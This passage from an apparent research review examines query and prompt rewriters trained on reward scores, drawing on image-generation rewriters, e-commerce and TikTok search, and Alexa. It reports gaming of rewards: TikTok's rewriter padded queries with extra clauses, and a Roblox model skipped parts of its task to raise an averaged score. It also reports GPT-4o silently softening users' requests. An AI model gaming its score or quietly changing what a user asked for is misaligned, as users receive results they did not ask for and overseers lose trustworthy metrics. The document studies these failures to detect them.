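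RATTPO's guesses for a photo of a vintage camera between two teacups in a greenhouse depended on the scorer. With ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences, it tried to specify the lighting and background blur. With DSG, it focused on placing the camera exactly between the cups. With models of two individual users' tastes, it described the camera in more detail for one user and the greenhouse in more detail for the other.

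Kim and colleagues measured this effect with models of ten users. Prompts optimized for one user raised that user's predicted preference by 0.197, but raised the average for the other nine by only 0.021. So the extra gain came mostly from fitting one scorer rather than from writing prompts that users in general would prefer. This supports the prediction about direction, although the result concerns added detail, not lost constraints.

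Part of RATTPO's gain on DSG also depended on which vision model answered the questions. The gain was 0.175 with the model used in the search, and 0.131 when a different model answered the same questions about the same images. This drop of about a quarter suggests mild overfitting to the scorer.

### A trained rewriter compared with its untrained version

*PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides much of the comparison that the audit lacks. Its rewriter starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads both text and images. After supervised training, the rewriter learns from grades that a frozen copy of itself gives to the generated images. The grades cover how well an image matches the original prompt, its visual quality and its general appeal to people. The following results are for 2,000 test prompts, and every image was compared with the user's original prompt.

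| Rewriter | Similarity | Aesthetic rating | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompts) | 0.282 | 6.106 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 0.245 | 6.136 | 1.195 |
| After supervised training | 0.280 | 6.198 | 1.201 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.291 | 6.307 | 1.218 |

The untrained model lost the most similarity, and reinforcement learning raised similarity above the level of the original prompts. Looks improved along with similarity, whereas better looks with lower similarity would have indicated drift. The training score had a strong anchor.

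When tested on the same prompts with a newer image generator, Promptist had a similarity of 0.283, about the same as no rewriting. Its earlier loss of similarity may therefore have depended partly on the older generator or the kind of prompt.

CLIP similarity is also a crude measure of fidelity. In a version where the rewriter was given a first image and feedback on it, untrained Qwen had a similarity of 0.261, still well below that of the original prompts. On TIFA, which scores images using questions about their content, it scored 87.5, compared with 76.1 for the original prompts. The two tests use different prompts, so both results could be accurate. But CLIP compares the image with the text as a whole, and extra scenery can lower the score even when every requested object is present.

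The way Tang and colleagues combined the three grades made a difference too. In a weighted sum, a gain in beauty can pay for a loss in accuracy. Their preferred score averages two terms that make this harder. One measures the overall distance from perfect grades, and the other depends only on the worst shortfall:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{\max_k w_k(1-r_k)}{\max_k w_k}$$

The grades $r_k$ run from 0 to 1. The weights $w_k$ are 0.5 for matching the prompt and 0.25 for each of the other two criteria. Suppose rewrite P gets 0.8 for the match and 0.7 for each of the other two, while the prettier rewrite Q gets 0.7 for the match and 0.9 for each of the others. Q has the higher weighted sum, 0.80 to 0.75. P does better on the worst-shortfall term, 0.8 to 0.7, and on the distance term, by a smaller margin.

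| Training, with image feedback | Aesthetic rating | PickScore (human preference) | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.223 | 22.254 | 88.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, weighted sum | 6.312 | 22.512 | 88.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, combined score | 6.318 | 22.526 | 91.4 |

With the weighted sum, looks and predicted preference rose while the match with the request fell by 0.8. The combined score achieved the same looks and a TIFA score 3.3 points higher. The comparison is close to an ideal controlled experiment, since only the formula for the score changed. The 0.8 drop is small enough to be chance, so the result is better evidence for the benefit of the combined score than for drift under the weighted sum. It also shows that including the original prompt in the score isn't sufficient by itself, because the weighted sum included it too.

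Even with the combined score, a rewriter can add details that suit the scorer. For a prompt requesting "an anthropomorphic bag of trash", PRISM's feedback was that the first image was creepy and lacked charm. The rewritten prompt then included a friendly, smiling bag with large eyes. The user hadn't said whether the bag should be friendly, and may have wanted a creepy one.

*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design in which one model both writes the prompts and grades the images. The rewriter learns by DPO from the highest- and lowest-graded candidates. The grading criteria include whether the requested objects are present, in the right number and in the right relation to each other. However, most images from rewritten prompts got a grade of 3 or 4. With grades this coarse,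 a difference in looks may mask a small loss of fidelity.

### What image scorers reward

Training a rewriter on an aesthetic score is risky if attractive images often score higher than accurate ones. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training an image generator, Janus-Pro, on one scorer at a time. The prompts stayed the same, so the experiment can't show query drift, but it shows what the scorers reward.

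Training the rewriter on HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer, raised the HPS score and the aesthetic rating but lowered measures of correct objects and composition. The images became vivid and oversaturated. Training on an object detector, or on a model that scores how well images match the prompt, improved the match but made the images look worse. Combining HPS with the detector gave more balanced results, but the images remained oversaturated.

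In another test by Hong and colleagues, on the WISE benchmark, HPS training raised the aesthetic rating from 0.379 to 0.612. It also raised consistency with the prompt, though by much less, from 0.242 to 0.296. So training a rewriter to favor attractive images doesn't necessarily make the generator less accurate than it was at the start. Training with the scorer mentioned above, which directly checks the match between image and prompt, raised consistency more, to 0.321.

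Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible flaws, such as distorted objects or duplicated limbs, and one that did not. An aesthetic predictor gave the flawed image the higher score in 118 pairs. HPS scored the unflawed image higher in 108 pairs, little better than guessing, and ImageReward did so in 133. These flaws differ from a mismatch with the request, but the results show how weakly such scorers respond to details that a person would notice.

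In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared nine existing scorers with people's choices between pairs of images. The best scorer agreed with people on 75% of pairs, averaged over four test sets, and ImageReward agreed on 65%. Some disagreement is unavoidable because people's tastes differ. When the researchers optimized an image generator against their own scorer for a long time, they observed "spurious object insertion or stylistic drift". A rewriter trained the same way could produce both effects just by adding words to the prompt.

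### Rewriters for text answers

Training on scores has a shorter history for rewriters of chat prompts and questions. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (BPO, 2023), Cheng, Liu and colleagues had a language model revise prompts using replies that people had preferred or rejected, then trained a rewriter to imitate the revisions. Human preferences shaped the examples, but the rewriter did not learn from a score on its own output. In *PRewrite* (2024), Kong, Hombaiah and colleagues trained a rewriter with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct results on labelled examples. It rewrote the instruction for a whole task and left each user's question unchanged.

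Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *QueryAligner* (2026), trained a rewriter on individual questions. (They are a different team from the Ma and colleagues who trained search queries for question answering.) To create the supervised examples, they retrieved documents for each question and had a language model write five new questions based on those documents. They used the one closest in meaning to the original as the target. This method can teach drift before any score is used. If the documents retrieved for the parrot owner discuss only general heater safety, all five questions may leave out the parrot, and the closest of them still becomes the target.

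The reinforcement learning stage used a score with four parts:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{sim}} + w_2 r_{\text{llm}} + w_3 r_{\text{fid}} + w_4 r_{\text{acc}}$$

The score has four parts: similarity to the original question, a language model's preference for the wording, a penalty for leaving out important names or relations, and the accuracy of the final answer. The similarity measure and the penalty explicitly tie the rewrite to the original question. Accuracy also helps prevent drift, since the correct answer is the answer to the original question. Only the preference for wording could easily favour a rewrite that changes the question.

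On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, accuracy was 51.5% without the reinforcement learning stage and 54.8% with it. When Ma and colleagues left out the supervised stage instead, accuracy fell to 33.5%, below the 50.7% of a basic system that didn't rewrite questions.

Unlike most developers of trained rewriters, Ma and colleagues checked whether rewriting preserved the questions' meaning. The cosine similarity between original and rewritten questions averaged 0.95, and human evaluators rated the rewrites 4.8 out of 5 on average for preserving information. The wording still changed considerably. Only 58% of the terms in a rewrite also appeared in the original, and the rewrites were about a fifth longer.

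These results suggest that serious drift was uncommon, but a small share of the questions could still have drifted badly. If 95% of the questions scored 5 and the other 5% scored 1, the average would still be 4.8. The evaluators also looked only for lost information, so an added constraint wouldn't have lowered their ratings. The training score rewarded the same kind of similarity that the similarity figure measures, so that figure isn't an independent check. Ma and colleagues measured the finished rewriter but not the supervised model it came from, so their checks don't show whether reinforcement learning made the questions more or less faithful.

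## Observations from deployed search systems

Trained rewriters now serve hundreds of millions of people, and some companies that run them have published accounts of what went wrong. In TikTok's video search, rewrites grew longer and broader while the training score improved. At two Chinese shopping sites, rewarding a rewriter for finding additional products made its results less relevant to the original query. Companies mostly judge the effect on real users by clicks, purchases or complaints, which are poor measures of drift.

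### A score built from clicks at TikTok

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter for searches people make just after watching a video. It receives the query and the last video viewed. If the parrot owner watches a video about cockatiels and then types "are heaters safe", the rewriter might produce "are heaters safe for cockatiels". That guess would help the owner but mislead someone asking about a child's bedroom.

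The score uses videos that people tended to click, videos they tended to ignore, and five random ones. TikTok's own relevance model, which also ranks videos in the live search, rates how well each video matches the rewrite. If $S_{\text{pos}}$, $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{rand}}$ are the average ratings for the clicked, ignored and random videos, the score is

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}} \left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

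The exponent 1.1 gives extra weight to matching the clicked videos, and the exponent 0.05 keeps the easy comparison with random videos from dominating.

A click-based score is a label-based score with noisy labels. Its formula doesn't include the original query, but the clicks are evidence of what people wanted. People also click on videos because they look entertaining, which is why Ren and colleagues avoided rewards based on later viewing at WeChat.

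For each search, the rewriter samples 30 rewrites and learns from pairs made of the two best and the two worst. If the original query clearly outscores all 30, it becomes the preferred output, so the rewriter can learn to leave a query unchanged. Four rounds of training raised the average score on test searches from 1.08 to 1.23. After training, only 58.9% of rewrites outscored the original query on the measure used in training. This fits the prediction that the average rises while a minority of requests score lower, although some of the other 41% may be ties.

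### Longer rewrites with better scores

During a pilot, the average rewrite grew slowly from week to week and the share reaching the 30-token limit rose sharply, while the reward metrics kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the model was appending clauses that named several possible intents. The relevance model slightly favours shared words, and clicked videos tend to cover more subjects than ignored ones, so the extra words raised $S_{\text{pos}}$ more than $S_{\text{neg}}$. The relevance model also received only the first 30 tokens, so running past the limit did not lower the reward.

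Suppose a plain rewrite has average ratings of 0.40 for clicked videos, 0.30 for ignored ones and 0.04 for random ones, giving it a score of 1.37. If extra clauses raise the rating for clicked videos to 0.44 and for ignored ones to 0.31, the score rises to 1.47.

This broadening is reward hacking, but only a mild form of query drift. A rewrite such as "heater safe for parrots, cats or babies, best heater to buy" still contains the owner's question. The added subjects dilute it, much as "parrot" stayed in the query but lost influence in the example of Rocchio's formula. For some users, this would be enough to push the useful videos down. Wen and colleagues don't report how often that happened or print any of the long rewrites.

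They responded with a penalty. If $L$ is the length in tokens and $c$ is 1 for a rewrite that hits the limit and 0 otherwise, the new score is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r \cdot \min(25/L,\ 1)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

Because $L$ can't exceed 30, the penalty never lowers a score by more than about 3%. In the invented example, the broad rewrite would still score higher, 1.43 to 1.37. The penalty can therefore change the outcome only when two rewrites have similar scores.

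To test it, Wen and colleagues trained two candidates on the same week of data and evaluated both on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Share of rewrites that hit the limit | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Average rating of clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Ratio of clicked to random | 11.38 | 11.83 |

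The rewrites became shorter with no apparent harm to performance. The 1.3% rise in the main reward means little, because Wen and colleagues include the penalty in that reward, and shorter rewrites incur a smaller penalty, which would by itself produce a rise of about that size. The rating of clicked videos doesn't include the penalty, and it rose by 5%. This fits poorly with the explanation of the incident, because if extra clauses had been inflating this rating, removing them should have lowered it. With one training run per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

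### Weekly retraining and its checks

TikTok retrains the rewriter every week on the latest search logs, starting from the version in use. An automatic check compares the candidate with the current version on the next week's logs. The candidate goes live only if three reward metrics improve and four stability metrics stay within set ranges. The stability metrics are the average rewrite length, the share of rewrites that reach the length limit, and two measures of the model's confidence in its word choices.

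Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. One failed because its main reward fell. The other three failed only on stability, so a check based on rewards alone would have passed them. Wen and colleagues conclude that such a system needs checks outside the reward, and the pilot incident supports that conclusion.

But none of the seven metrics compares the rewrite with the original query. A fluent rewrite of normal length that dropped the parrot would pass all four stability checks. The reward comparison is always with the previous version, which may have the same fault.

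In early March, TikTok upgraded the relevance model, which also changed the training score. This was an opportunity to see whether rewrites shift towards what a new scorer rates highly. Wen and colleagues report a one-week disturbance in the reward metrics but don't describe any change in the rewrites.

### Keeping the original query in use

TikTok's search uses the rewrite alongside the original query at all three stages of ranking, an approach that resembles result fusion. The rewrite retrieves additional videos, and its relevance ratings adjust the ranking. Wen and colleagues also tried replacing the original relevance signal in the last stage. Average engagement rose on some measures, but queries whose intent the rewriter had misjudged returned more irrelevant results, because no original signal remained to correct the ranking. More unsafe content also got through. They give no figures,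 but the result supports the prediction that drifted rewrites do less harm when the original request stays in use.

The further claim that adding the rewriter is, in the limit, never worse than leaving it out is too strong, because the last stage multiplies the rewrite's rating into the overall relevance score. Suppose a video about heaters and parrots has an original rating of 0.8 and a general safety video has 0.6. If a drifted rewrite gives them 0.5 and 0.9, the products are 0.40 and 0.54, and the general video ranks higher.

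After launch, users less often changed their query and searched again. Wen and colleagues read this as direct evidence that the results had moved closer to what people wanted, but people also stop searching when they give up or when an entertaining video distracts them. Training on clicks makes distraction a real possibility. A rewrite that names several intents could also reduce repeat searches by returning results for each of them. Human reviewers preferred the new results in side-by-side comparisons, which is better evidence, but Wen and colleagues don't report the size of the preference or the instructions the reviewers followed.

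### Shopping sites that trade relevance for more products

E-commerce reports provide better evidence of drift because several measure whether the products retrieved by a rewrite are relevant to the original query.

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, began using a rewriter called BEQUE in October 2023. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search*, trained versions of it on different scores. The relevance score is the share of a rewrite's products that Taobao's relevance model classifies as relevant to the original query. The increment score measures how many relevant, high-quality products the rewrite adds, and irrelevant products don't lower it.

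The rewriter learned both by imitating the candidate rewrites and from how they ranked by score. With fewer candidates per query, training relied less on imitation and more on the score.

| Version | Relevance | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a score | 62.6% | 133.2% |
| Trained on relevance | 62.3% | 164.0% |
| Trained on increment, 5 candidates | 58.8% | 190.3% |
| Trained on increment, 4 candidates | 57.7% | 198.7% |
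| Trained on increment, 3 candidates | 56.6% | 205.4% |
| Trained on increment, 2 candidates | 53.3% | 215.6% |

Relevance fell steadily as the increment score gained influence, but barely changed when relevance was the score. This is some of the clearest evidence that optimizing harder for a score can make a rewriter drift from the request. Peng and colleagues chose the version with four candidates and considered the small loss of relevance acceptable. In live search, Taobao combines the products found by the rewrite with those found by the original query, which limits the damage.

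The loss in relevance was proportionally larger on rare queries for which the search finds few relevant products. On these queries, relevance was 7.2% for a model fine-tuned on ordinary query pairs, 2.4% for the increment-trained version, and 4.1% for the version trained on relevance itself.

JD.com, another Chinese shopping site, has used a trained rewriter since August 2025. In *Relevance Matters*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested parts of its training score separately, using GRPO each time. They measured recall using products that users had clicked.

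| Score used in training | Recall | Relevance to original query |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 63.7 | 72.3 |
| New products only | 47.2 | 34.0 |
| Relevance only | 34.1 | 84.2 |
| Full score | 67.9 | 69.7 |

The score for new products did not measure whether they were relevant, and relevance fell by more than half. The starting model and algorithm stayed the same, so the contrast strongly supports the prediction that rewrites move towards whatever the scorer rewards. A bonus for short rewrites with different wording had a milder effect. When Dai and colleagues added it to a score that combined clicks, relevance and new products, recall rose from 62.4 to 70.2 and relevance fell from 69.0 to 64.2.

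The JD rewriter also labels each of its rewrites as relevant or irrelevant, and the search discards those labelled irrelevant. In one example, it turned "Xiaomi pad" into "tablet", dropping the brand, and correctly labelled the result irrelevant. The labels agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time. The last stage of training lowered relevance from 72.3 to 69.7, although Dai and colleagues present the whole framework as improving it.

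A newer Taobao system lets rewrites drop constraints on purpose. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a men's linen blazer for a beach wedding, costing 500 to 800 yuan, with no solid black and no large patterns. Few products match all those words, so a rewriter sends several looser queries. A second model, the verifier, then checks each product against the full original request. The rewriter's score is the number of different products that pass, divided by a fixed budget of 100.

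| System | Precision in top 20 | Recall in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing search | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rewriter only | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Verifier only | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.82 |

More than half of the rewriter's top products failed to meet the request, but the verifier removed most of them. Leaving out reinforcement learning lowered the full system's precision to 0.73 and its recall to 0.72. Human experts judged these results independently of the verifier. Training on a score can therefore improve precision and recall when both the score and the live system check results against the original request, even if individual rewrites are unfaithful to it.

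*RL-based Query Rewriting with Distilled LLM for online E-Commerce Systems* (Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) shows how rewrites of the same query changed during training, which company reports rarely do. However, the system was a university experiment with simulated shoppers. "Red necklace" eventually became "affordable red necklaces for women", which adds two constraints. "Maternity shorts" first became "women shorts" and later "maternity shorts for pregnant women", so further training restored a constraint that an early rewrite had lost. The average relevance of the products to the original queries rose from 0.663 to 0.707 for one of the two trained models.

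### Game search at Roblox

In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn a player's query into a search plan. The plan includes a cleaned-up query, several additional queries, words to exclude and attributes such as genre. The plan's score averages seven parts, and for most of them language-model judges compare the plan with the original query. One judge checks that the cleaned-up query keeps everything of substance.

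With the full score, the share of cleaned-up queries that passed this check rose from 84.2% to 87.6%, and nDCG@20 for the games players went on to choose rose from 45.2 to 54.1. Fidelity is rarely measured both before and after training, and here it improved along with the results. The earlier model turned the query "slime tower" into a search for tower defence games, a different genre, while the trained model searched for slimes and towers.

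Choi and colleagues also trained a version on only the quality of the final results and the output format. It scored 0.732 on the judged quality of the results, against 0.715 for the version trained on the full score. But its average over all seven parts fell to 0.820, below the 0.836 from before reinforcement learning, and its nDCG@20 was only 50.6. The judge of the final results also had the original query, so a single check against that query at the end of the process protected the parts of the plan less well than separate checks did.

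The model trained with GRPO learned to raise its full score by writing fewer additional queries. The full score is an average that leaves out any part that doesn't apply, and additional queries usually scored lower than the other parts. If six parts score 0.9 and the additional queries score 0.6, the average is 0.86, and writing no additional queries raises it to 0.9. The model also classified queries as needing no search more often. Like the copying rewriters studied in *SAGE*, it had learned to avoid the task rather than drift off topic.

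### Voice assistants that learn from complaints

Amazon's Alexa learns rewrites from people who rephrase a request after it fails. In Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, a session fails if the user interrupts with a word such as "stop", or gives up after Alexa can't carry out the request. Every other session counts as a success. The system scores a possible rewrite $t$ of a request $s$ roughly as

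$$\text{score}(t) = P(\text{users move from } s \text{ to } t) \times P(\text{success after } t)$$

and uses the best one if it beats the original request. This corrected "play maj and dragons" to "play imagine dragons". But it also changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs", and a request for one Lil Wayne album to a request for another.

The formula explains the generic rewrites. Suppose that after a failed request for a playlist, 25% of users name it correctly and 40% settle for shuffling their songs. If the first request works 80% of the time and the second 95%, multiplying each share by its success rate gives scores of 0.20 and 0.38, so the system shuffles the songs. Human annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites accurate, so such errors were uncommon. Amazon blocks rewrites that cause more complaints than the original request, but a generic rewrite that users tolerate would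 pass.

Retraining creates a further problem, because the new data reflect the rewrites already in use. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", a mishearing that Alexa rewrites to "play team by lorde". Once the rewrite works, "play theme" looks successful, so the system drops the rewrite and the failures return. If the system instead treats its own rewrites as part of what users asked for, it can learn that a request and a bad rewrite mean the same thing. Their solution separates users' requests from the system's rewrites and checks whether people do better with the rewrite or without it. With repeated retraining, the older model got worse and the new one improved.

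TikTok's weekly logs carry a similar risk. People can click only on videos that the search shows them, and the previous week's rewrites affected which videos it showed. The logs used to check each candidate have the same bias, and Wen and colleagues describe no correction for it.

### What company reports leave out

The table lists the main results with real users. The last column gives any published check of the live results, either by people or against the original request.

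| Report | System | Length of test | Main result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | TikTok | Not given | Fewer repeat searches, size withheld | Reviewers preferred the results, size withheld |
| Wang and colleagues | Taobao AI Search | One month | Click-through rate from 9.4% to 11.9% | First page met every constraint in 84% of 200 cases, against 41% without the system |
| Peng and colleagues | Taobao (BEQUE) | 14 days | Sales value +0.40% | None |
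| Dai and colleagues | JD.com | 7 days | Conversion rate +0.181% | None |
| Choi and colleagues | Roblox, additional queries only | 4 days | Game plays from search +0.34% per user | None |
| Ponnusamy and colleagues | Alexa, 2019 | Over two weeks | Failures down by more than 30% | None |
| Ponnusamy and colleagues | Alexa, 2022 | Nearly six weeks | Failures down by 23% to 31%, depending on language | None |

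Every result is positive, as we'd expect if companies seldom publish failed launches. The faults they describe are mostly ones they had already fixed, as LinkedIn's researchers had with copied text, or had decided to accept. These reports can show that a failure happens in practice, but not how common it is across the industry. Withheld effect sizes also matter, because a tiny improvement can be statistically significant with TikTok's traffic.

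The BEQUE and JD.com figures compare each new rewriter with the previous one, so they miss any harm that both cause.

Engagement metrics are also too coarse to detect drift that affects few users. BEQUE rewrites about 27% of Taobao's search traffic. If 4% of those rewrites drifted, and each drifted rewrite cut spending by a tenth, total sales would fall by about 0.1%. A 0.40% gain would mask that loss. Some drift might even raise sales, since a shopper who asked for a cheap heater may buy an expensive one that the rewrite surfaced.

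## Audits of drift and tests of ways to limit it

Audits compare rewrites directly with the original requests, a comparison that click and sales figures don't provide. The audits found clear drift in about 5% of rewrites by capable untrained models and in up to 17% of rewrites by some trained ones. Three papers from 2026 describe ways to limit drift, but none includes a test with its safeguard removed.

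### What direct audits found

Sarkar and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite failed chat prompts, answer the rewrites and judge the results. Nobody had trained the model on a score for this task. The new replies won 79.6% of comparisons with the old ones and lost 19.1%. The win rate ranged from 73% for creative writing to 87% for technology questions.

Some of this gain probably came from the chatbot rather than the rewrites. The old replies came from whichever chatbot the user had talked to, and GPT-4o never answered the original prompts for comparison. The test with Llama-3-8B showed that a stronger chatbot can raise the win rate even with the same rewriter.

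Five people rated how well the rewrites kept the user's intent in 100 of the conversations, with at least two people scoring each rewrite on a three-point scale. On average scores, 74% of the rewrites kept the intent strongly, 21% kept it somewhat, and 5% scored lower. A middle average can mean that both raters chose "somewhat" or that they chose opposite ends of the scale, so the 21% may include some serious drift. With only 100 conversations, the true share of clear failures could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The raters also wrote the paper and knew which prompt was the rewrite, which may have made them lenient.

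Most of the worst cases were writing requests with explicit or inappropriate content. GPT-4o made them more acceptable, often changing the request completely. One rewrite that led to a worse reply was based on the assumption that the user wanted a story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". A chatbot may have good reasons to refuse the original request, but a user would notice a refusal and might not notice a silent rewrite. Training on reply quality could make such rewrites more common, because a full answer to a milder request usually scores higher than a refusal.

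The raters found that 74 of the 100 rewrites relied on assumptions about the user, and they considered 65% of those very plausible. But plausible assumptions weren't clearly linked to better replies. If plausible and implausible assumptions earn similar scores, training on those scores does little to make a rewriter's assumptions more plausible.

Lee, Jeong and Hwang (2025), in *From Token to Action*, audited a search system that runs for up to 16 steps. At each step, a language model rewrites the query, reorders the documents or stops. The rewrites draw on the documents found so far, so the process resembles repeated pseudo-relevance feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each rewrite kept the original query's intent, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.98 at the first step and fell gradually to 0.91 at the sixteenth, while the retrieval score rose. Lee and colleagues conclude that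 the system causes no meaningful drift.

That conclusion rests on a single scorer, with no reported check against human ratings. The scoring prompt asked about intent but also told the model to base its score on how similar the two queries were, so a rewrite that added a useful technical term could lose points. An average of 0.91 could mean that every rewrite was slightly off, or that 9% had lost the intent entirely. The averages also cover different queries at different steps. Half of the queries finished within six steps, so the later scores come from the harder ones that remained, which may explain part of the decline.

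The headline figures in the WeChat study by Ren and colleagues don't show whether the WeWrite rewriter drifted more than Gemini because it was smaller or because it didn't reason before answering, but other data in the study help answer that question. The last column below divides each model's drift rate by the share of queries it rewrote.

| Rewriter | Parameters | Reasons first | Drift per rewrite |
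|---|---|---|---|
| WeWrite | 0.8 billion | No | 15% |
| WeWrite | 2 billion | No | 17% |
| WeWrite | 4 billion | No | 17% |
| AWHCP | 2 billion | Briefly | 15% |
| AWHCP | 8 billion | Briefly | 14% |
| WeFair | 0.8 billion | No | 10% |
| Qwen3.8, no special training | 27 billion | No | 10% |
| Qwen3.8, no special training | 27 billion | Yes | 6% |

Model size made little difference to drift in WeWrite or in AWHCP, a rewriter whose training score includes recall, but reasoning reduced drift in Qwen3.8. The smallest WeFair model drifted less than a WeWrite model five times its size, which suggests that the training method or data matters more than size in this range. Drift rates for the models before training are missing, so it is unknown how training on downstream scores affects drift.

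### What each measure of fidelity misses

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors indicates how similar the texts are. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed safeguard that rejects a rewritten instruction if its cosine with the original is below 0.60. The safeguard accepted every rewrite in the test, including 56 that changed the meaning and 15 that were faithful. One of the 56 changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it, and its cosine with the original was 0.96. Choosing the best threshold for the test texts would have raised balanced accuracy only from 50%, the level of guessing, to 58%.

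Changing a single word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement can change nearly every word. The safeguard did especially badly on changed quantities. On one set of test texts, it scored an edit that changed a quantity as more suspicious than a faithful rewrite in only 7% of pairs. For deleted constraints, which matter most here, the figure was 47%, about the same as guessing.

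The best two embedding models distinguished reversals from paraphrases in 79% to 90% of pairs when both shared the same number of words with the original. But real rewrites vary in how many words they share, and no single threshold worked for all of them. A rule that combined cosine with word overlap reached 75% balanced accuracy on one set of texts and 53% on a separately written set. Frias used small sets labelled by one person, so the exact figures are uncertain.

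Cosine similarity can miss changes in meaning, especially in long texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other changes in meaning that nearly identical wording can hide, such as swapping subject and object. For example, "can heaters damage parrots" and "can parrots damage heaters" contain the same words but mean different things. The average cosine similarity of 0.95 reported for QueryAligner's rewritten questions is therefore weak evidence that they kept their meaning.

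**LLM judges.** A language model can recognize a reversed instruction, but its ratings need checking. In the chat experiment, GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings in 82% of comparisons, while the human averages were that extreme in 12%. GPT-4o agreed moderately with the human raters on the comparisons that people did not call ties (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

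The judge's instructions also affect an audit. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a study of rewritten reports, tells its judge to compare only the two texts and not to fact-check the source. The same rule makes sense for user requests, because when a question contains a false assumption, a judge that considers accuracy may prefer a rewrite that changes the question.

A judge from the same model family as the rewriter may share its blind spots. In *PersonaForge* (2026), a Claude model expanded short queries into detailed user scenarios, which GPT-5.5 and two people then audited. None of the three found a scenario that no longer served the original need, though GPT-5.5 found shifts in secondary details in 9.5%. The 600 judgments covered only 200 scenarios, so the true drift rate could still be about 1.5%. The researchers had also removed some of the material in quality control before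 the audit.

Automated checks can also miss changes that people notice. In *VEILED-SH* (2026), language models rewrote forum posts about self-harm as prompts for chat and search services. After the rewrites had been through automated quality checks, two reviewers found that about 10% didn't preserve the severity of the original post. The true rate may be lower, because a single objection counted as a failure and the reviewers, who were authors of the study, often disagreed.

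A constraint checklist breaks the request into parts and tests each one. For the parrot owner's question, the parts could be electric heaters, parrots and whether the heaters are safe. The five-part audit of image prompts worked in a similar way. When Ren and colleagues selected training examples, their LLM judges checked whether the subject, task, type of answer and essential constraints had stayed the same.

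Programs can check some of these parts with little computation. Lee and colleagues give the example of a physics problem about a metal ball hitting a door that gives all the sizes, weights and speeds. O1-Pruner, a model trained to shorten its reasoning, reduced it to "calculate angular speed after a collision using conservation of angular momentum". A search engine might still find a useful page with this query, but a chatbot couldn't solve the problem from it. A program that looked for the original numbers would detect that they were missing.

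Checklists miss anything they don't list. This includes constraints the rewriter adds, unless an item covers additions. Checklists also can't test for wishes the user never expressed.

**Human raters.** People understand requests well, but an outside rater still has to guess what the user wanted. As with the WeChat judge, high agreement can also mislead when drift is rare. In *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026), a program, an LLM judge and people checked rewritten problems in turn. Two annotators agreed on 95% of 240 rewrites. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

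$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For one of the three types of rewrite, the annotators agreed 91% of the time but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, because both annotators accepted nearly everything.

The user is the best source of information about what a query means. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing early in a conversation, when there is little context.

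### A procedure for detecting drift

These findings suggest the following test for a rewriter trained on a score:

1. Log each original request along with its context, the rewrite, the output and the version of the rewriter.
2. Choose a fidelity judge that played no part in training. Give it the original request, and check it on human-labelled rewrites that include plenty of drifted ones.
3. Run versions saved throughout training on the same unseen requests, and plot the training score against fidelity.
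4. Count the requests that got worse outputs than they would have without rewriting, judging both outputs against the original request.
5. Compare every version with the untrained rewriter.
6. Read the rewrites with the largest gains in training score, plus a random sample.

TikTok's weekly checks leave out fidelity. The table shows what the full procedure might find for 1,000 unseen requests. All the numbers in this example are invented.

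| Version | Training score | Requests rewritten | Rewrites flagged as drift | Drift per rewrite | Outputs made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Untrained rewriter | 0.64 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 150 |
| 500 steps | 0.70 | 750 | 36 | 5% | 120 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.74 | 800 | 64 | 8% | 130 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.78 | 850 | 119 | 14% | 190 |

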